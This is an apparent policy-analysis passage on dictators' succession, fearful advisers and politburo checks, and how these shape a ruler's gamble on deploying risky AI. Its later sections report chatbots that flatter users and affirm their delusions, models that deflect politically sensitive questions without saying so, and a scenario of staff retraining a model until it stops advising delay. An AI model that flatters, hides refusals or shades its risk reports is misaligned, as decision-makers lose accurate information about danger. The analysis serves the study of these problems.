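Without an heir, insiders expect a struggle when the ruler dies, and the losers may go to prison or be killed. Suppose a general values ruling the country at 50, keeping his present position at 0 and being purged at −50. If he waits for the struggle, he has a 20 percent chance of winning it and a 50 percent chance of being purged, so waiting is worth −15. A coup now would have a 40 percent chance of success, and failure would mean a purge, so it is worth −10. He therefore attempts a coup, even though he would prefer the present ruler to live forever. If a recognized heir cuts his chance of being purged to 10 percent, waiting is worth −5 and he stays loyal, even though he gives up any hope of ruling.

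A ruler who names an heir creates a rival. The political scientist John Herz described this "crown prince problem" in 1952, and the economist Gordon Tullock developed it in his book *Autocracy* (1987). The heir gains from the ruler's death, and officials start seeking his favor while the ruler is still alive, so the ruler may replace him. If the heir faces a 10 percent chance each year of losing his place, he has an 81 percent chance of keeping it for two years but only a 35 percent chance for ten. An heir whose ruler is healthy may have a long wait, and therefore has some reason to try to take power early.

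*Last step to the throne*, a game-theory paper, reaches a similar conclusion about timing. The ruler tolerates his successor less as the successor grows stronger, but has less reason to replace the successor once the ruler's own death is near. Conflict is most likely in the middle of their relationship. A fixed order of succession could make conflict more likely, since the ruler can't pick somebody less threatening.

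Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* reviews several examples from Chinese history. Mao's heir after Liu Shaoqi was Lin Biao, who died in a plane crash while fleeing the country after his son plotted to assassinate Mao. Mao then considered Wang Hongwen before settling on Hua Guofeng, five months before his own death in 1976. Hua had little time to build support and lasted barely two years as paramount leader. Deng Xiaoping outmaneuvered him and later purged his own first two protégés.

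### What succession rules do

Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, found that formal succession rules protect dictators from coup attempts. Under such rules, ambitious insiders have more to gain by waiting, so plotters find it harder to recruit them. This is a substantial benefit, because coups account for about a third of exits from power in autocracies. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites Frantz and Stein for that figure.

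A ruler might adopt a succession rule only once he is already safe, in which case the rule did not cause his security. Dictatorships at high risk of a coup do seem less likely to have a vice president, so estimates may overstate how much these rules protect rulers.

*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) covers 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Rivals deposed fewer monarchs where the eldest son inherited than where the crown passed by election or to a brother. A son is usually much younger than his father, so he can wait for the throne, and the nobles know whom to support.

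Few modern dictators can copy this. In *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes*, an early version of her research, the political scientist Anne Meng examined autocratic successions from 1946 to 2015 and found that hereditary ones were extremely rare. She also found that having a ruling party did not strongly predict a peaceful succession. In *Winning the Game of Thrones*, Meng (2021) argues that constitutional rules matter more because they can reduce the threat of a coup, which lets the incumbent leave peacefully, and can give the designated successor enough power to take office peacefully.

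A ruler's death endangers most regimes less than these struggles suggest. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *When Dictators Die* (2016), counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and the regime survived in 92 percent of cases. Knutsen's warning that personalist regimes usually collapse with their rulers covers violent falls as well as natural deaths, and a ruler who dies naturally has probably left a stronger regime than one killed by rebels. Insiders also share an interest in keeping their posts. An aging ruler's regime is therefore more likely to outlive him, but his successors can still reject his policies, as Stalin's did.

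### The rulers of late 2026

Three of the four rulers in the table are in their seventies or older.

| Ruler | Age at end of 2026 | Current term ends | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | 73 | Second half of 2027, as party leader | No visible heir |
| Vladimir Putin | 74 | 2030 | No named heir; the prime minister would act as president until an election |
| Donald Trump | 80 | January 2029 | The vice president, J. D. Vance, would take over if he died |
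| Kim Jong Un | About 42 | No fixed date | His teenage daughter is a possible heir |

The Chinese Communist Party will hold its 21st Congress in the second half of 2027 (The Straits Times, *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*). Xi will then be 74, and most observers expect him to take a fourth term as party leader, which would last until he is about 79. Wu (2025), in *The Dictator’s Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress*, sees no serious challenge to him. Czin (2025), in *Plotting the Course to Xi’s Fourth Term*, expects the main question at the congress to be whether Xi identifies an heir.

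Xi Jinping faces a dilemma over naming an heir, according to Asia Society Policy Institute analysts cited in 14ymedio's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada*, an October 2026 report by the Spanish news agency EFE. Delay preserves his authority for now, while naming an heir would give power to a subordinate whose decisions he can't fully control or predict. In the same report, the China scholar Xulio Ríos says Ding Xuexiang, a 64-year-old vice premier, is worth watching, but sees no conclusive sign that Xi has chosen him. The writer Deng Yuwen, whose views appear in Fakti's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for*, looks instead to officials born in the 1970s who are now reaching senior provincial posts. Someone that young could wait longer for power, but few of them have had time to build support in Beijing, where recent purges have also thinned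 the leadership.

If Xi died or fell ill without an heir, the party's rules would give little guidance. Its charter says the Central Committee elects the general secretary, but the Politburo has to convene that meeting, and the general secretary has to convene the Politburo. Asia Society points out that it is unclear how the process would start without a general secretary. During an AI emergency, officials might lose days arguing over who could order a system shut down. A new leader might also want to prove himself quickly, as Deng did by invading Vietnam in 1979. An early victory in AI could do that, so the months after a succession are dangerous even if the old ruler was careful.

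Putin has the same problem, although Russia's constitution at least specifies who would act in his place. His last permitted term would end in 2036, when he would be 83. Kim has the longest horizon of the four, barring illness. South Korea's intelligence service said in January 2024 that his daughter was his most likely successor, and she is young enough to wait for decades. The American vice president can't become president by winning over a few generals, and Trump must leave office under the constitution whether or not he trusts the next president. His age gives him a shorter horizon than most presidents, but it isn't a reason for his colleagues to move against him first.

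### Deadlines, monuments and longer life

Verkkouutiset's *Kiinan tilanne kiristyy* summarizes an article by two American political scientists, Jost and Mattingly, who suggest that Xi may become more willing to go to war over Taiwan if he feels he is running out of time. They say he has ordered his forces to be ready for an operation against the island by 2027, though the connection between that order and his age is their inference. They also write that no legacy would be worse than having tried to take Taiwan and failed.

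China's technology targets are open to the same interpretation. In 2017 Xi brought the party's date for basically achieving modernization forward by fifteen years, to 2035, when he will be 82. The government's AI plan from the same year aims for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, when he will be 77. He could plausibly live to see both. But faster growth than the party had planned for would also justify an earlier date, and Chinese leaders were setting long-range targets decades before Xi took power.

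Trump has tied technology to himself more openly. In May 2025 he said that Golden Dome, a planned missile shield, should be fully operational before the end of his term. In December 2025 he announced a "Trump-class" battleship. Elected politicians of any age like to finish projects while they can take credit for them, so neither announcement is much evidence about the effects of old age. A deadline like Golden Dome's can still do harm if engineers skip tests to meet it.

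Some rulers have also talked about living much longer. On September 3, 2025, as Putin and Xi walked to a military parade in Beijing, a live microphone picked up Putin's interpreter telling Xi that repeated organ transplants might make people younger and even immortal. Xi answered that, by some predictions, people might live to 150 this century. Putin later confirmed to reporters that they had discussed the subject. Neither man mentioned AI or said he expected to benefit personally.

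Life extension matters here because some AI developers promise it. Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that advanced AI might help double the human lifespan, to about 150 years. Suppose a ruler of 74 expects to live 12 more years and thinks that racing offers a 10 percent chance of 50 years beyond that, while careful development would come too late for him. If he counted only his own years of life, he would accept up to a 29 percent chance that the system killed him at once. No public evidence connects any ruler's AI policy to such a hope. Kim, who is three decades younger than this hypothetical ruler, could probably live to benefit from careful development, so the same hope would give him much less reason to hurry.

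## Advisers who withhold bad news

Every calculation so far has used the ruler's own estimate of the odds. He gets that estimate from other people, and it may be badly wrong if they fear him.

### The dictator's dilemma

Wintrobe (1998) argues in *The Dictator's Dilemma* that a dictator can't tell whether people admire him or only pretend to. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was most proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him all their prizes for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe adds that the more people fear a ruler, the less he knows what they think, and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

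Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, agree that fear hides discontent but doubt that it always endangers the ruler, because the police who frighten people into silence also protect him. In their model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether he is popular. Crowds always cheer a popular ruler, and they cheer an unpopular one with a probability *f* that rises with repression. If his chance of being popular was *a* beforehand, then after hearing cheers it is

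*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

Suppose that *a* is 40 percent (the numbers are invented). Under mild repression, with *f* at 10 percent, cheers raise the ruler's chance of being popular to 87 percent, and the opposition does not challenge him. Under moderate repression, with *f* at 50 percent, cheers raise it to only 57 percent. The opposition may now think a challenge is worth trying, so the ruler must either call out his security forces, perhaps for nothing, or gamble that the cheers are real. Under harsh repression, with *f* at 90 percent, cheers barely change his chance of being popular. But his police are already on the payroll and cost little to call out, so he calls them out every time and survives.

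Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania lost such a gamble in December 1989. He addressed a crowd that his officials had assembled in Bucharest to support him, but the crowd jeered him, and he was executed four days later.

The most feared ruler may therefore know the least about his people and still be the safest. Police can protect him from plots and uprisings he doesn't know about, but they can't stop a foreign army that is stronger than he thinks or repair an AI system whose faults nobody mentioned to him.

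### Why a ruler may prefer a mediocre adviser

A ruler's choice of advisers can make his ignorance worse. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued that an able vizier is better at seeing threats to the ruler, and therefore at judging when to betray him. A ruler who fears treason may prefer someone loyal and less able. Their *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026) extends this argument into a theory of "degenerate autocracy", in which repression and bad advice reinforce each other.

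In each round of the model, the ruler appoints an adviser whose competence, θ, he knows. The ruler is vulnerable to a challenger with probability *v*, but can't observe whether he is. The adviser receives a signal of whether the ruler is vulnerable, which is correct with probability θ, and privately learns the reward, *r*, that the challenger would give him. He then reports to the ruler, who decides whether to take a costly precaution. The ruler falls only if he is vulnerable and takes no precaution.

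An adviser who sees danger can therefore bring the ruler down by telling him that all is well. If the ruler survives anyway, he learns of the lie and punishes it. With a wage *w* for honesty and a punishment π for lying, the adviser lies if

*r* > *w* + (*w* + π)(1 − *v*)(1 − θ) / (*v*θ).

With *w* = 1, π = 9 and *v* = 0.2, an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time lies for any reward above 5.4. An adviser who is right 70 percent of the time lies only for a reward above 18.1, because he trusts his signal less and worries that the ruler will survive to punish him.

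The table continues this invented example, on the assumption that the challenger's offer is large enough to tempt the able adviser 60 percent of the time and the mediocre one 20 percent, and that the precaution lowers the ruler's payoff by 10.

| | Able adviser (θ = 0.9) | Mediocre adviser (θ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ruler falls | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| Chance that he takes the precaution | 10.4% | 30.4% |
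| Expected cost if falling costs him 40 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Expected cost if falling costs him 70 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

A ruler who could retire safely picks an able adviser, but one who expects his successor to kill him picks a mediocre adviser, accepting more false alarms in exchange for a lower risk of treason.

Killing a defeated rival makes a challenge in the next round less likely, but it also gives the ruler a reputation for killing. Whoever defeats him later will kill him too, since sparing him would risk his return. He therefore has more to lose and appoints less competent people. In Egorov and Sonin's model, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone kills, since a ruler who expects to die whatever he does gains nothing by sparing a rival. The model can also have an equilibrium in which rivals spare one another, and Egorov and Sonin point out that 17 of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth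 century held the office more than once.

Egorov and Sonin think that even highly institutionalized regimes can have this problem, because councils, ministries and professional staffs don't help if the leader decides whose advice he hears. A council makes treason harder, since its members must coordinate their lies, so he can risk appointing abler people. But he still appoints less able ones as he has more to lose. By the definitions used here, such a regime has become personalist, whatever its constitution provides.

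The theory explains poor information better than it explains reckless decisions. In the table, the ruler with the mediocre adviser takes the precaution about three times as often, so bad advice makes him more cautious about threats to his rule. Egorov and Sonin blame the invasions they cite on inner circles that failed to warn of disaster, and accept that treason wasn't the cause. They reason that a ruler who picks mediocre people for his own safety also gets mediocre advice about everything else. Their model also leaves out a simpler reason for silence. Many real rulers have punished advisers who honestly reported danger, whereas the ruler in the model pays them for it.

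### What Stalin, Saddam and Putin heard

Soviet agents gave Stalin detailed warnings before Germany invaded on June 22, 1941. On June 17 his state security chief, Vsevolod Merkulov, passed on a report from a source in the German air ministry that preparations were complete and the attack could come at any time. Stalin wrote an obscenity on it and called the source a "disinformer". Stalin had executed several of Filipp Golikov's predecessors as head of military intelligence, and Golikov was more careful than Merkulov. In March he had sent Stalin a fairly accurate description of German invasion plans, but concluded that rumors of war that spring were probably British or German disinformation.

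After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian archives released many of the intelligence reports that had warned Stalin of the German invasion in 1941. David Murphy, a former CIA officer, used them in *What Stalin Knew* (2005). They show that the bad news reached Stalin and that he rejected it. He had some grounds for doubt, since earlier warnings had named dates on which no attack came, and he suspected Britain of trying to draw him into the war. Fear seems to have affected the conclusions his officials presented more than the facts they reported.

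Saddam Hussein's subordinates hid bad news from him. The American military's *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), by Kevin Woods and colleagues, used records captured after the 2003 invasion and interviews with dozens of senior Iraqis to reconstruct how his command worked. Officers had reported that their units were ready when they weren't, and weapons officials had reported progress on projects that barely existed. Abd al-Tawab Mullah Huwaysh, who ran the weapons industry, explained why people withheld bad news with a story from 1982. Saddam had asked his ministers for candid advice on the war with Iran, and the health minister suggested that he step down for a while. The minister's wife received his body in pieces, and the other ministers then insisted that Saddam stay.

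In early April 2003, with American troops approaching Baghdad from the south, Saddam told his generals that this was a deception and that the main attack would come from Jordan. Raad Hamdani, a Republican Guard commander who was fighting those troops, objected without success. Baghdad fell a week later. Interviews with captured generals need some caution, because the generals had a strong motive to blame the defeat on Saddam. But the captured records include false reports written before the war, which can't have been excuses for losing it.

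The evidence on Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in February 2022 is much thinner. Egorov and Sonin describe it as anecdotal, and it comes mostly from journalists and foreign intelligence officials. They write that Putin had come to rely on old acquaintances over professional officials, gave high posts to as many as seven former bodyguards, and ignored expert advice unless it fully supported the war. Some accurate warnings were public. Three weeks before the invasion, Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel, wrote in a Russian military weekly that hopes of a quick victory had no serious basis. Reporters have since written that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, assured the Kremlin that Ukraine's government would soon collapse, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether FSB officers believed this.

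Flattery can't fully explain why Putin expected Kyiv to fall within days, because American intelligence agencies expected the same and had no reason to please him. Secrecy probably contributed. By most accounts he told few officials about the planned invasion, so many who could have described the likely cost of sanctions or the state of the army never had the chance.

All three cases are famous because they ended badly. They show how fear can distort what a ruler hears, but not how often, because feared rulers who get good advice and avoid disaster attract less attention.

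### Competing channels and democratic mistakes

Some autocrats work hard to stay informed. China's leaders have run opinion polls that only officials may read and maintained a petition system. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) reviews research suggesting that Chinese censors leave up much criticism of officials, which reveals local failures, and concentrate on posts that could help people organize. A ruler can also have several agencies report on the same question, so that the others may expose any agency that lies.

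Such competition works only if the agencies gain by being right. In 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, Chinese provinces competed to report enormous harvests because Mao rewarded large numbers. Most of his many sources of information were wrong in the same direction. Saddam also had several intelligence services, but they spent much of their effort watching the army and one another. Rulers can get better advice after they ease repression. Repression in Spain had fallen sharply before Francisco Franco appointed the technocrats who reformed the economy in the late 1950s. Egorov and Sonin consider this consistent with their theory.

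Elected leaders also discount unwelcome warnings. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, General Eric Shinseki, the American army's chief of staff, told the Senate that occupying the country would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, called such estimates "wildly off the mark". Egorov and Sonin note that the decision to invade relied partly on a dramatic underestimate of the later costs. Democracy made Shinseki's warning safer to give. He lost influence but kept his freedom, and because he gave his estimate in public, legislators and voters could use it. They still didn't stop the war, and voters re-elected President George W. Bush the next year.

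### Who tells the ruler how dangerous an AI system is

The decision to gamble on AI depends on *d*, the added chance of disaster, which only technical specialists can estimate. If a ruler punishes delay, the engineers have reason to give him a low estimate, and each manager who passes it up to him has reason to lower it further.

The result depends on whether the ruler allows for advisers withholding bad news. In the report's first example, a ruler who bears the full loss races only if *d* is below 2 percent. Suppose a new system has a 20 percent chance of containing a serious fault, and deploying a faulty system leads to disaster one time in four, so *d* is 5 percent before any tests. Sound systems always get a clean report. The table shows how much a clean report lowers *d* when the staff are candid and when they are frightened.

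| | Candid staff | Frightened staff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty systems that get a clean report | 10% | 90% |
| Actual *d* after a clean report | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| *d* if the ruler assumes that his staff are candid | 0.6% | 0.6% |

A ruler who knows that his staff are frightened waits, because a 4.6 percent risk is above his limit. A ruler who believes their reports races, and the danger is more than seven times what he thinks it is. Fear among staff is therefore most dangerous when the ruler is overconfident, as he may well be after hearing mostly praise for twenty years. Discounting staff reports does not always make a ruler more cautious, since Stalin discounted his staff's warnings.

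A ruler also has less choice of technical specialists than of ministers, because few people can build or test the most advanced systems. He can't easily replace these specialists with old friends, but he can put an old friend in charge of them, and the friend then decides which test results the ruler sees. In a democracy, engineers at a private company may not fear the president, but their employer can still lose money or a government contract by reporting a fault. Laws that protect people who report dangers would help, as would inspectors whom the company doesn't pay, but both would help less under a ruler who can ignore the law and dismiss the inspectors.

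### Whether AI advisers would help

An AI adviser has no family for the police to threaten and, unless it has aims of its own, nothing to gain from a change of ruler. In Egorov and Sonin's model *r* would be zero, so the ruler could have the ablest adviser without fearing that it would betray him. But he would still need people to build and maintain it, and a challenger could bribe them.

The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn the concentration of information, the main handicap of twentieth-century dictatorships, into an advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) reply in *Spirals of Delusion* that the underlying problem is political, because officials falsify the figures their careers depend on, and an AI system trained on false figures gives false answers. Democracies have biased systems too, but open criticism gives them more chances to notice and correct the bias.

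The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this by taking 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and scoring them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content (Farrell, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, 2023). Yang's later summary, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, reports that AI becomes less accurate at censorship as repression increases, especially during political crises. People who censor themselves leave few examples of what they would otherwise say. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy considerably, but adding more censored posts barely helped. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cautions that such foreign data have limits because political talk inside China uses its own coded language.

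Yang measured censorship, not advice to rulers, and the difference matters for AI safety. A system that learns public opinion from censored posts has no better data, but one that estimates *d* could read the test records directly. Faking thousands of detailed records consistently is harder than writing a reassuring summary, so AI could get some bad news past the managers who would have removed it, provided that the engineers ran the right tests and nobody deleted the results.

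An AI adviser would also have to report what it found. Liu and colleagues gave ten AI models the same political requests, set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse the requests set in China. They also refused some requests for plain criticism of the government, although they could distinguish it from calls to organize, and in Chinese they tended to deflect questions instead of openly refusing them. A ruler could order a model without these limits, but the officials who prepare his briefings might still use the ordinary one. A deflection would be worse for them than a refusal because they might not notice that anything was missing.

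In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and a coauthor argue that censorship and propaganda can also influence AI developed in democracies, because developers there train it on text from around the world. A foreign model therefore does not give a ruler a fully independent second opinion.

Flattery by chatbots is a problem in every country. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, a researcher named Moore says chatbots often put a user's delusions in a positive light and dismiss evidence against them. In *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a Princeton study as finding that AI that agrees with its users can make them more certain without bringing them closer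 to the truth.

Unlike the ordinary users in these findings, a head of government would have staff to check the answers, but the same staff would choose and adjust the system and would have reason to pick one he liked. If he complained each time it advised delay, they could retrain it until it stopped, without anyone ordering it to lie. He could guard against this by giving the raw test records to several systems from rival makers and asking each to argue against deployment. That would be a very small burden compared with a disaster, but he would have to want the answer and not punish the people who brought it to him.

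## Collective leadership in communist party-states

Colleagues who see the same reports as a ruler can correct his estimate of the odds, and if they can outvote or remove him, they can stop him from acting on a mistaken one. Communist party-states have a long history of this kind of collective leadership. A Central Committee, often made up of several hundred senior officials, formally elects the politburo.

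### How a politburo can restrain its head

A politburo's members can insist on seeing the information their leader sees, vote on large decisions, share control of appointments and remove him from office. The power to remove him matters most, because a leader nobody can remove can hide reports and ignore votes. He can weaken that power if he influences who joins the Central Committee, by filling it with people who owe him their careers and who then elect the politburo that should check him.

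*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) models when such an arrangement lasts. In the model, a ruler holds some of the country's power, such as troops, police and offices, and recruits enough allies to have the total he needs to govern. No court can enforce his promises to them, and their only threat is to rebel in favor of a challenger.

Suppose that governing takes 60 percent of all power (the numbers are invented). A ruler who holds 10 percent needs allies who hold another 50. Outsiders hold the remaining 40, so a challenger who wins all of them still needs 20 from the ruler's allies, or 40 percent of the allies' power. If the ruler's own share grows to 30 percent, he needs allies who hold only 30, and the challenger needs two-thirds of their power. If the ruler's share reaches 40 percent, the challenger needs all of his allies.

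Allies also can't safely ask one another what they plan to do. Each has a private impression of what the challenger would give him, and in the model he rebels if it exceeds

ρ(*b* + *r*),

where ρ is the share of allies a rebellion needs, *b* is what the ruler gives him now and *r* is the punishment for a failed plot. With *b* = 1 and *r* = 4, he wants at least 2 from the challenger when 40 percent must defect, and at least 3.3 when two-thirds must. A ruler who gains power therefore makes a plot need more people and makes each of them harder to recruit.

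Regular meetings help because without them, allies can't tell whether the year was bad or the ruler kept the proceeds. They have to threaten rebellion whenever he says there is nothing to share, so even an honest ruler may fall in a bad year and has less to gain from honesty. Suppose half of all years are bad, the ruler owes his allies 40 percent of the proceeds in a good year, and half of all rebellions succeed. Without meetings, he keeps his promise only if he values next year's rewards at least 89 percent as much as this year's. If allies see the accounts at meetings, the threshold falls to 73 percent. But if only one rebellion in ten would succeed, the thresholds rise to 98 and 93 percent, and most rulers would cheat with or without meetings.

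Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, distinguishes "contested" dictatorships, in which allies can still threaten the ruler, from "established" ones, in which they no longer can. A politburo can meet every week in either kind. If its members read an AI system's test records and objected to a dangerous deployment, they could expect the ruler to listen in a contested dictatorship, but would have no way to make him stop in an established one.

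### The Soviet Politburo with and without Stalin

Boix and Svolik use the Soviet Politburo as evidence, because its formal rules changed little while the balance of power around it changed greatly. After the purges of 1936 to 1938, Stalin made the important decisions with four to eight men he chose. They often met late at night and kept no record of their decisions. Between 1950 and 1952, when his health was failing and he was often away from Moscow, the ruling group met without him about 40 times a year. Without Stalin there to ignore the rules, the same men set up and followed a system of committees with fixed members, procedures and agendas, which became the basis of collective leadership after his death in 1953.

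Nikita Khrushchev soon dominated the new leadership. In June 1957 several senior colleagues, fearing that he would purge them, tried to remove him in the Presidium (then the name of the Politburo). Boix and Svolik interpret this as members noticing a grab for power and weighing which side would win. Torigian (2022), in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, attributes the outcome to the army and to the plotters' crimes under Stalin. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defense minister, refused to accept the Presidium's decision and flew Central Committee members to Moscow on military planes. He then accused two of the plotters, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, of having approved 38,679 executions under Stalin. Members shouted "Butchers!" and Khrushchev survived, although his colleagues removed him in 1964.

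The two explanations overlap, since Zhukov's support was part of the balance of power, but they differ on how much votes matter. In 1957 the plotters had a majority in the Presidium, so Khrushchev's side moved the decision to the larger Central Committee. Zhukov, as defense minister, could use military planes to fly its members to Moscow.

### How real Deng's rules were

*China in Xi's "New Era"* (Shirk 2018) describes how Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues tried to prevent another Mao by introducing fixed terms, term limits and a retirement age, giving more authority to government agencies, and holding regular meetings of the party's leading bodies. Jiang Zemin gave up the party leadership in 2002 and Hu Jintao in 2012. Shirk considers these orderly successions the centerpiece of the system. Yet Xi Jinping overrode the system within a few years, and by the end of his first term he had more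 personal power than Jiang or Hu had ever held.

Miller writes in *The 18th Central Committee Leadership with Comrade Xi* that China's 1982 party congress essentially restored the collective leadership created in 1956. That system hadn't stopped Mao from launching the Great Leap Forward in 1958 or the Cultural Revolution in 1966.

Torigian doubts that Deng ever shared power. In the interview *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao* (Kuo 2022), he recounts that Chen Yun, a party elder, asked General Secretary Zhao Ziyang why the Politburo Standing Committee held no meetings. Zhao answered that he was only a secretary and that Chen should ask Deng. Chen wanted a chance to speak his mind, but he never openly challenged Deng. Torigian attributes Chen's restraint partly to the party's fear of chaos after the Cultural Revolution, its taboo against factions, and Deng's special relationship with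 the army.

That relationship had already helped Deng defeat Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor. At an army celebration in August 1977, a giant portrait of Deng appeared on stage and the crowd rose to applaud, although Hua was still leader and Deng had been back at work for less than a month. The party leadership declared it a serious political incident, and staff officers mocked the announcement. Torigian, who calls such struggles a "knife fight with weird rules," concludes that personal prestige and compromising material decided them more than policy did, and that the army and police could choose whose orders to obey.

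Miller has described a gradual, deliberate institutionalization of Chinese politics since Deng, while *Balances, Norms and Institutions* argues that it never happened. The retirements of Jiang and Hu are the best evidence that rules constrained China's leaders. But neither man had Deng's prestige or hold on the army, so their retirements can't show that the rules would have restrained a stronger leader.

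Shih (2023), in a review of Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, accepts much of the evidence but thinks Torigian dismisses institutions too readily. He points out that only a handful of people at the top of each party ever competed for power. Zhukov commanded enormous forces but never sought the top post, because the principle that the party controls the army was deeply ingrained. Shih adds that people can make a rule more credible by following it, even without outside enforcement. His examples show that rules limited who could compete for power and how, but not that rules limited what the winner could do with it, which matters more for a dangerous technology.

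Weeks counts Khrushchev and Deng among the leaders whom elites could restrain. If they were largely free of restraint, as Torigian's account suggests, some of the conflicts she attributes to checked civilian regimes, such as China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979, should be attributed to unchecked rulers. The gap in conflict between the two kinds of regime would then be wider than in her figures.

But Torigian also told Kuo that the leaders in his cases did not fall because their policies were unpopular or because colleagues thought them incompetent. In a crisis, colleagues tended to rally around the leader, since a power struggle might bring down the regime. If that is typical, a party could survive an AI disaster without punishing the leader responsible. The threat of punishment that raised the ruler's *L* in the report's first example would then be weak. Torigian's cases all come from the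 years after a dictator's death, though, and may be a poor guide to calmer periods such as Hu's decade in power.

Vietnam has kept more of its collective leadership than China has. Its party usually divided the highest offices among several people, and the Central Committee could defy the Politburo, as it did in October 2012 when it refused a Politburo request to discipline the prime minister, Nguyễn Tấn Dũng. Nguyễn Văn Linh had stepped down as Vietnam's party leader in 1991, although Shirk calls Jiang's later departure the first by a communist ruler who neither died in office nor lost it in a coup. Vietnam may now be moving in China's direction. Tô Lâm, a former minister of public security, became party leader in August 2024, after anti-corruption investigations had ended the careers of several possible rivals. Compromising material and control of the police seem to have mattered in Vietnam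 as well.

### Gambles that the whole group approved

A politburo that can restrain its leader may itself favor a bad gamble, as Argentina's junta did in 1982. The Soviet leadership refused to send troops to Afghanistan in March 1979 but agreed to in December.

The Politburo's March 1979 meeting on Afghanistan began without Leonid Brezhnev, the general secretary, who planned to join the next day, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of CPSU CC Politburo Discussions on Afghanistan* (1979). In the translation in the Bukovsky Archive's *Afghan situation* (2016), Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko supported a proposal by Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, to rule out sending troops. Gromyko warned that the Soviet army would be the aggressor and would have to shoot at the Afghan people. He also expected that an invasion would prevent a meeting between Brezhnev and President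 Carter.

By December, Hafizullah Amin had seized power in Kabul and killed his predecessor. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that Soviet leaders feared he was about to side with the Americans. According to *Alexander Lyakhovskiy's Account of the Decision of the CC CPSU*, Brezhnev discussed an invasion in his office on December 8 with Andropov, Gromyko, Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov and the party ideologist Mikhail Suslov. Andropov and Ustinov argued, among other things, that American missiles in Afghanistan could threaten the Baikonur space center and that Pakistan and Iraq might use Afghan uranium for nuclear weapons.

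Two days later Ustinov told Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, to prepare 75,000 to 80,000 troops. Ogarkov called the plan reckless and said such a force could not stabilize the country. Ustinov asked whether Ogarkov was going to teach the Politburo. General Vasily Zaplatin, an adviser to the Afghan army, said the intelligence services had exaggerated the danger. Ustinov showed him a KGB telegram contradicting this and told him the leadership needed to decide.

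The Politburo unanimously approved the invasion of Afghanistan on December 12, 1979. Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, opposed it and stayed away. The handwritten decision, *CC CPSU Politburo Resolution # 176/125* (1979, Wilson Center Digital Archive), calls Afghanistan "A" and refers to the invasion only as "measures". It lists Brezhnev and ten others as present and puts Andropov, Ustinov and Gromyko in charge of carrying out the measures. Some members signed it on December 26, the day after troops began crossing the border.

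Most of the Politburo therefore met and had a vote, but a few men had already settled the question and controlled the intelligence, and by Lyakhovskiy's account everyone knew how Brezhnev would receive an objection. *Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan Was Not a Grand Design* (Byrne and Savranskaya, 2012) summarizes a conference at which former decision-makers blamed faulty intelligence, excessive secrecy and a paralyzed leadership. The March refusal suggests that the heads of the KGB, the army and the foreign ministry were the real check on an invasion, and once they changed their minds, nobody else could stop it.

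The Soviet biological weapons program is a closer precedent for AI, because it involved a new technology that could escape its makers' control. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972. About a year later, Brezhnev's government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that secretly developed them, and the program grew to employ tens of thousands of people. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had promoted the military uses of genetic engineering. The program gave officers a new weapon and biologists money and laboratories for a field that Stalin's government had crippled. The few officials who knew its purpose mostly belonged to the institutions that benefited, and secrecy hid it from foreigners and from Soviet officials who might have objected.

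In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the biological weapons program continued for more than a decade. No rival faction used the accident against the program's sponsors, because almost nobody could find out what had happened. A collective leadership might likewise conceal an accident at a secret AI laboratory and continue the work.

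Japan's leaders in 1941 had even more power to block one another. The army or navy could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister. The army refused to give up its war in China, and the navy wanted to advance south toward the oil in the Dutch East Indies. In July the leadership approved a move into southern Indochina while preparing for a possible war with the Soviet Union. The United States responded by cutting off Japan's oil. Several admirals doubted that Japan could win a long war against America. But the navy had justified its budget by preparing for one and would not openly refuse to fight, and on December 1 the leaders agreed on war.

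In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder explains such decisions as bargains among factions. Each faction supports the others' projects in return for their support of its own, and together they take on more enemies than any would have chosen alone.

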